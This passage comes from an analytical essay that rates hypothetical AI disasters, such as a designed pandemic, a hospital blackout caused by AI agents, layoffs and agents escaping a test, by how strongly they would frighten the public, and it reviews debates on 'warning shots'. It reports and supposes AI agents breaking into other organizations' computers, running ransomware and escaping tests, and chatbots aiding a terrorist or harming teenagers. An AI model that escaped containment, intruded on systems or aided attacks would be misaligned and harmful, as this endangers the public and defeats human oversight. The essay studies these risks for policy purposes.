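- Infrastructure attack: AI agents working for criminals or a foreign state shut down a region's hospitals or electricity for several days, and some patients die.
- Military accident: an AI targeting system mistakes civilians for soldiers in a foreign war, and dozens die.
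- Mass layoffs: large employers dismiss two million office workers within a year, and many of them cite AI.
- Harm to children: several teenagers die after long conversations with chatbots.
- Deepfake fraud: criminals imitate relatives' voices and faces to steal the savings of hundreds of thousands of people.
- Escaped agents: a company finds that its agents broke out of a test and into other organizations' computers, without hurting anyone.

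The ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements. They assume the American public of late 2026, and a sensible person could rate many of the events one step higher or lower.

| Event | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Signal value | Ready images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | High: kills millions who had no choice | Medium: people remember COVID-19, but not a designed virus | High: someone else could do it again | High: full wards, empty streets |
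| Infrastructure attack | Medium: some deaths, but over in days | Medium: blackouts are familiar, AI attackers are not | High: other regions have similar systems | High: dark wards, people stuck in lifts |
| Military accident | Medium: sudden deaths, but far away | Medium: mistaken strikes are old, machine targeting is newer | Medium: could pass for an ordinary error of war | High: decades of films about armed machines |
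| Mass layoffs | Medium: beyond workers' control, but not deadly | Low: everyone knows what unemployment is | High: people still in work may expect to be next | Medium: cleared desks, but no single scene |
| Harm to children | Medium: deadly, but not for many at once | Medium: chatbots are familiar, their effect on a child is not | Medium: a warning about chatbots more than about AI in general | High: a teenager alone with a phone |
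| Deepfake fraud | Low: costs money, rarely lives | Low: a new version of an old crime | Low: each case resembles the last | Medium: easy to imagine, but little to film |
| Escaped agents | Low: nobody suffers | High: few people know what an agent can do | Medium: alarming to experts, obscure to others | Low: only computer records to show |

| Event | Identifiable victims | Personal relevance | Clear link to AI | Available remedy |
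|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Medium: countless stories, none of which stands for all | High: anyone can catch it | Low: the virus doesn't reveal who or what helped design it | Medium: rules for laboratories and AI models, but vaccines come first |
| Infrastructure attack | Medium: patients who missed treatment | High: everyone needs both services | Medium: records may show an agent, but a gang or state sent it | High: security standards and duties to report attacks |
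| Military accident | Medium: families, if reporters can reach them | Low: most Americans don't expect to be targets | Medium: armies keep secrets and may blame an operator | Medium: a rule requiring human approval, which enemies may ignore |
| Mass layoffs | High: two million people can speak for themselves | High: most households depend on a wage | Medium: employers say AI, economists may disagree | Medium: benefits and retraining, but no agreed way to save the jobs |
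| Harm to children | High: named children, and parents who testify | High: many parents have a child who uses chatbots | High: saved conversations show what the chatbot wrote | High: age limits, warnings and liability |
| Deepfake fraud | Medium: many victims, some too ashamed to speak | High: anyone with a phone and a bank account | Medium: an unrecorded call leaves no proof that the voice was fake | High: refunds from banks and stricter identity checks |
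| Escaped agents | Low: the victims are organizations | Low: daily life goes on | High: the developer itself confirms it | High: incident reports and outside audits |

The infrastructure attack is the only event besides harm to children with no low rating. Attacks that didn't involve AI show how much disruption to daily life matters. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, a technical feat that few people outside the security profession remember. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although the criminals never reached its controls, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. Within three weeks, the US government had ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. A hospital attack could have a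 similar effect. The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen in Ireland?* (2026) describes how a 2021 attack on Ireland's health service led to thousands of cancelled appointments and forced some hospitals back to paper records.

Fear could also increase demand for AI, and not only after a pandemic. A power company attacked by AI agents would want its own AI agents to defend it. After a military accident, some people would want to ban machines from choosing targets, but others would point out that each machine at the front may spare a soldier.

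### The pandemic in full

Almost everything about a pandemic tends to cause fear. The victims did not choose the risk, nobody can be sure of avoiding it, and most adults remember a recent one. But before anyone could reasonably blame AI, investigators would have to establish that someone made the virus and that AI made a real difference to their ability to do so.

Tracing an event to its source can take years. Scientists still dispute where the virus behind COVID-19 came from, almost seven years after it appeared. Finding a human culprit is slow too. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in 2001, suspicion fell on al-Qaeda and Iraq. The FBI did not publicly identify its main suspect, a scientist at an American army laboratory, until 2008.

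The second may be harder. The developer of an AI model might have deleted its records of a suspicious conversation, and it would have good reason to play down the importance of any it kept. If the group had run a freely downloadable model on its own computer, the developer would have no records. If investigators did find the conversation, the developer could argue that the same facts were available in a library.

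Some invented numbers show how much fear could be lost along the way. Suppose that 90 percent of people are frightened, that a third of these come to believe AI helped to make the virus, and that half of those blame AI at least as much as the people who used it. The share of the public that the pandemic has made afraid of AI is then

0.9 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 15%

An identified terrorist would attract much of the blame, as identified wrongdoers tend to. The estimate could also be far too low. If police published a conversation in which a chatbot corrected the terrorist's mistakes, the link would be as direct as in the lawsuits over the teenagers' deaths, and the estimate would immediately rise from "low" to "high".

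Even then, as *Will there be warning shots?* suggests, a company could reply that its model gave in to the terrorist because it was not clever enough to see through him. The paper predicts that companies would conclude they should build more intelligent models. It also describes a discouraging precedent. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and before 2020 experts had warned that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. Whether or not COVID-19 began that way, it gave the world a strong reason to stop the riskiest work. In August 2025 the research was still continuing in most countries, though the United States was moving to withdraw public funds from it. A suspected link to a disaster may also fail to bring about a ban on AI, which is a hugely profitable industry and not one small field of biology.

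### Mass layoffs in full

Layoffs, by contrast, need no expert explanation, because people understand what losing a salary means and millions have experienced it. Before any such event, most Americans expected AI to destroy jobs but not their own. Layoffs at a neighbour's firm would probably change their minds about their own jobs faster than any forecast.

However, even when each worker loses a job suddenly, the national total builds up gradually. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Two million extra dismissals spread evenly over a year would add about 167,000 a month, a rise of around 10 percent. Economists could take months to distinguish a rise of that size from a mild recession. If all two million came in a single month, dismissals would more than double, and the increase would be obvious.

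People would also dispute the cause of the job losses. A chief executive who hired too many people in a boom may tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, while one who is replacing staff with AI may call it restructuring to avoid a boycott. Economists would disagree in their estimates of how many of the jobs would have disappeared anyway.

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, estimated that imports from China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses built up over a decade, and people argued over how many were due to trade and how many to automation. The United States didn't impose broad tariffs on Chinese goods until 2018. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, job losses came all at once and the pandemic was the obvious cause. Congress passed about $2 trillion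 in relief within weeks.

Layoffs could well become the AI issue that most affects elections, but without causing much fear of AI itself. People who lose their jobs may be angrier with their employer than with the software, and they need money first. A government can respond to both without checking whether developers can control their models.

### How long it takes to learn that AI was involved

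Cyberattacks leave more evidence of AI than viruses do, but the 2026 cases show that this evidence can still be slow to arrive and hard to interpret. In July, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, noted that the case was billed as the first such attack that an AI agent had run from beginning to end with no human directing it. Two days later, Сизов (2026), in *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*, reported a clarification from Sysdig's Michael Clark that a person had set up the operation, supplied the servers and chosen the victim before the agent carried out the technical work. Both descriptions have some basis, and a newspaper could report the case as either "AI attacks company" or "criminals use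 new tool".

An attack on a group of British schools that September was even more ambiguous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*, investigators at the security firm Bitdefender concluded from the timing of the commands that an AI model had entered some of them and a person the rest. Bitdefender published its findings on 3 November, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

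Attribution also depends on people choosing to speak. The Irish Times describes how an OpenAI agent got into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public roughly two weeks after that. The delay mattered little because nobody had suffered any obvious harm. But a blackout holds the public's attention for days or perhaps weeks. If people learn three months later that AI caused it, most will already have accepted another explanation.

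### The dispute over warning shots

Writers who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether a smaller disaster would help prevent it. The checklist is relevant to four of their positions.

#### A visible disaster will bring action

Stuart Russell, who has often compared AI with nuclear power, predicts in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* that after an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, "People will say, 'shut it down'," and investors will lose trillions of dollars. He meant this as a reason for companies to make AI safe first. An unnamed chief executive told Russell that such a disaster was the best case. According to Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive thought governments would otherwise not intervene until a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

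A speaker quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* thinks history suggests that nothing will happen "until the AI starts killing people". Russell says a disaster would be enough to bring action, whereas this speaker says one is necessary. The speaker's claim is too strong if it covers modest measures, since California passed SB 53 without any deaths to point to, but it is more plausible for a halt to AI development.

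The best reply to Russell is that Chernobyl did not end nuclear power everywhere, since France kept it even though Italy gave it up. *Will there be warning shots?* adds an objection specific to AI, which is that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a weaker system, and they may learn to fear only that kind. The objection assumes that an AI system's abilities improve together. If AI systems remain brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, one of them might try something very dangerous and fail publicly.

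#### An unprepared public will misread it

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the usual result of an AI disaster would be "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". She imagines an AI system that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. The first reports blame a power cut, another hospital suspects a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, the public has stopped paying attention.

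Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognize it quickly and see what to do next. Her example is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had studied why computers were supposed to be unable to converse, so when one did, she left her job and started a campaign within months. She concludes that campaigners must educate the public before a disaster.

The best reply is that an explanation can still frighten people when it comes after the event. Weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, a short account of it horrified many people in Engagious's focus groups. People can also misread an accident in a way that makes them more afraid. After Chernobyl, many concluded that all reactors were unsafe, though the Soviet design and the way its operators used it were major causes of the explosion. But a focus group hears one account without interruption, while after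 a real disaster the company, its critics and the president would all offer their own. People who had understood the danger beforehand would then be harder to mislead.

#### Small incidents make people stop listening

*The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that small AI incidents may do harm by getting people used to them. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. On this account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, while the technology is still weak, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the alarm is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as foolish. The page says this has already begun with deception and escape attempts, which AI systems first showed in minor and unconvincing ways.

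Habituation is a real danger and fits the low ratings for deepfake fraud, where each new case looks like the last. But the evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI researchers had seen more of the small incidents than anyone, so habituation should have affected them most, yet they reacted most strongly to the summer's break-ins. Common Dreams reports that the journalist Stephen Witt noticed a "vibe shift" among them, and that many insiders supported an open letter calling for an international body to slow development. The share of the public who thought AI could threaten humanity was about the same in 2023 and 2026, though growing indifference should have lowered it. Many people had not heard of the incidents and so could not have grown used to them.

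A defender of the theory could answer that belief is the wrong thing to measure, because someone may still believe AI is dangerous but stop reading articles about escaped agents. A better test would be to show people reports of several similar incidents over some weeks and record whether each report alarmed them less than the one before.

#### Leaders will act to save themselves

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger thinks politicians don't need a disaster to take AI seriously. He argues that people compare AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because they were unlikely to die in it. An AI catastrophe could kill them and everyone they know. Once they understand this, they should treat it as seriously as the threat of war. Krueger points out that governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

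This argument doesn't depend on public fear or on most of the checklist. The best reply is that the heads of AI companies already know they might die and have not stopped. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that they are "really quite terrified" but can't leave the race, because any company that stops alone will lose its investors to a rival. A government could bind every company in its country at once, but governments also have rivals. When American leaders understood what an atomic bomb could do, they built one before Germany could. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to carry it out. Leaders who fear for their lives may therefore act quickly and still make the danger worse.

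### Everyday harms and security agencies

Layoffs, harm to children and deepfake fraud are the three events closest to daily life, and governments already have laws and agencies to handle them. Labour ministries deal with unemployment, consumer agencies with fraud, and courts and child-protection laws with products that endanger children. A pandemic, an infrastructure attack or a military accident would be most likely to lead governments to reorganize their security agencies, but hardly anyone has lived through one that AI clearly caused.

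People are angriest about the parts of AI that are closest to them. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes how a councilman in Indiana who had approved a data centre woke up to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". It also claims that caring a lot about AI is no longer correlated with knowing a lot about it. If so, politicians will face strong feelings about AI from people who have never thought about biosecurity.

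The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026, focuses on security. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). It has commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and AI model control and accountability (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). Its committees deal with incident reporting, infrastructure, and law enforcement (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Neither list includes jobs or children, two of the main AI themes in the midterm campaigns.

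The division isn't complete, because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is one of three vice chairs, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers and religious organizations. The group has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. They could cover more than its committees do.

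The task force also shows that security officials may need much less public fear to act than the checklist implies. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton explains why the task force is considering making companies report incidents. He cites a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The case would score low on nearly every condition, but it involved the government's own website. Clayton said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", though there is little sign that many of them had heard of the visa applications.

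Some remedies could serve both sides. Clayton also said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and the parents who sued Character.AI and OpenAI relied on much the same principle. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, and that political ideology made no clear difference. But a parent who wants age limits and an official who wants secure power stations can both support "regulation" without supporting the same bill. Security agencies also have a second task, keeping the United States ahead in AI, which may conflict with restraint. Clayton told CNBC that the country needs to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

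An attack on hospitals would come closest to uniting the two sides, because nearly everyone has been a patient or visited someone in hospital, and the security agencies already work to protect hospitals from foreign hackers. Afterwards, the two sides would most easily agree on better protection for hospital computers. That would save lives in the next attack, but it would not limit the AI systems that made the attack possible.
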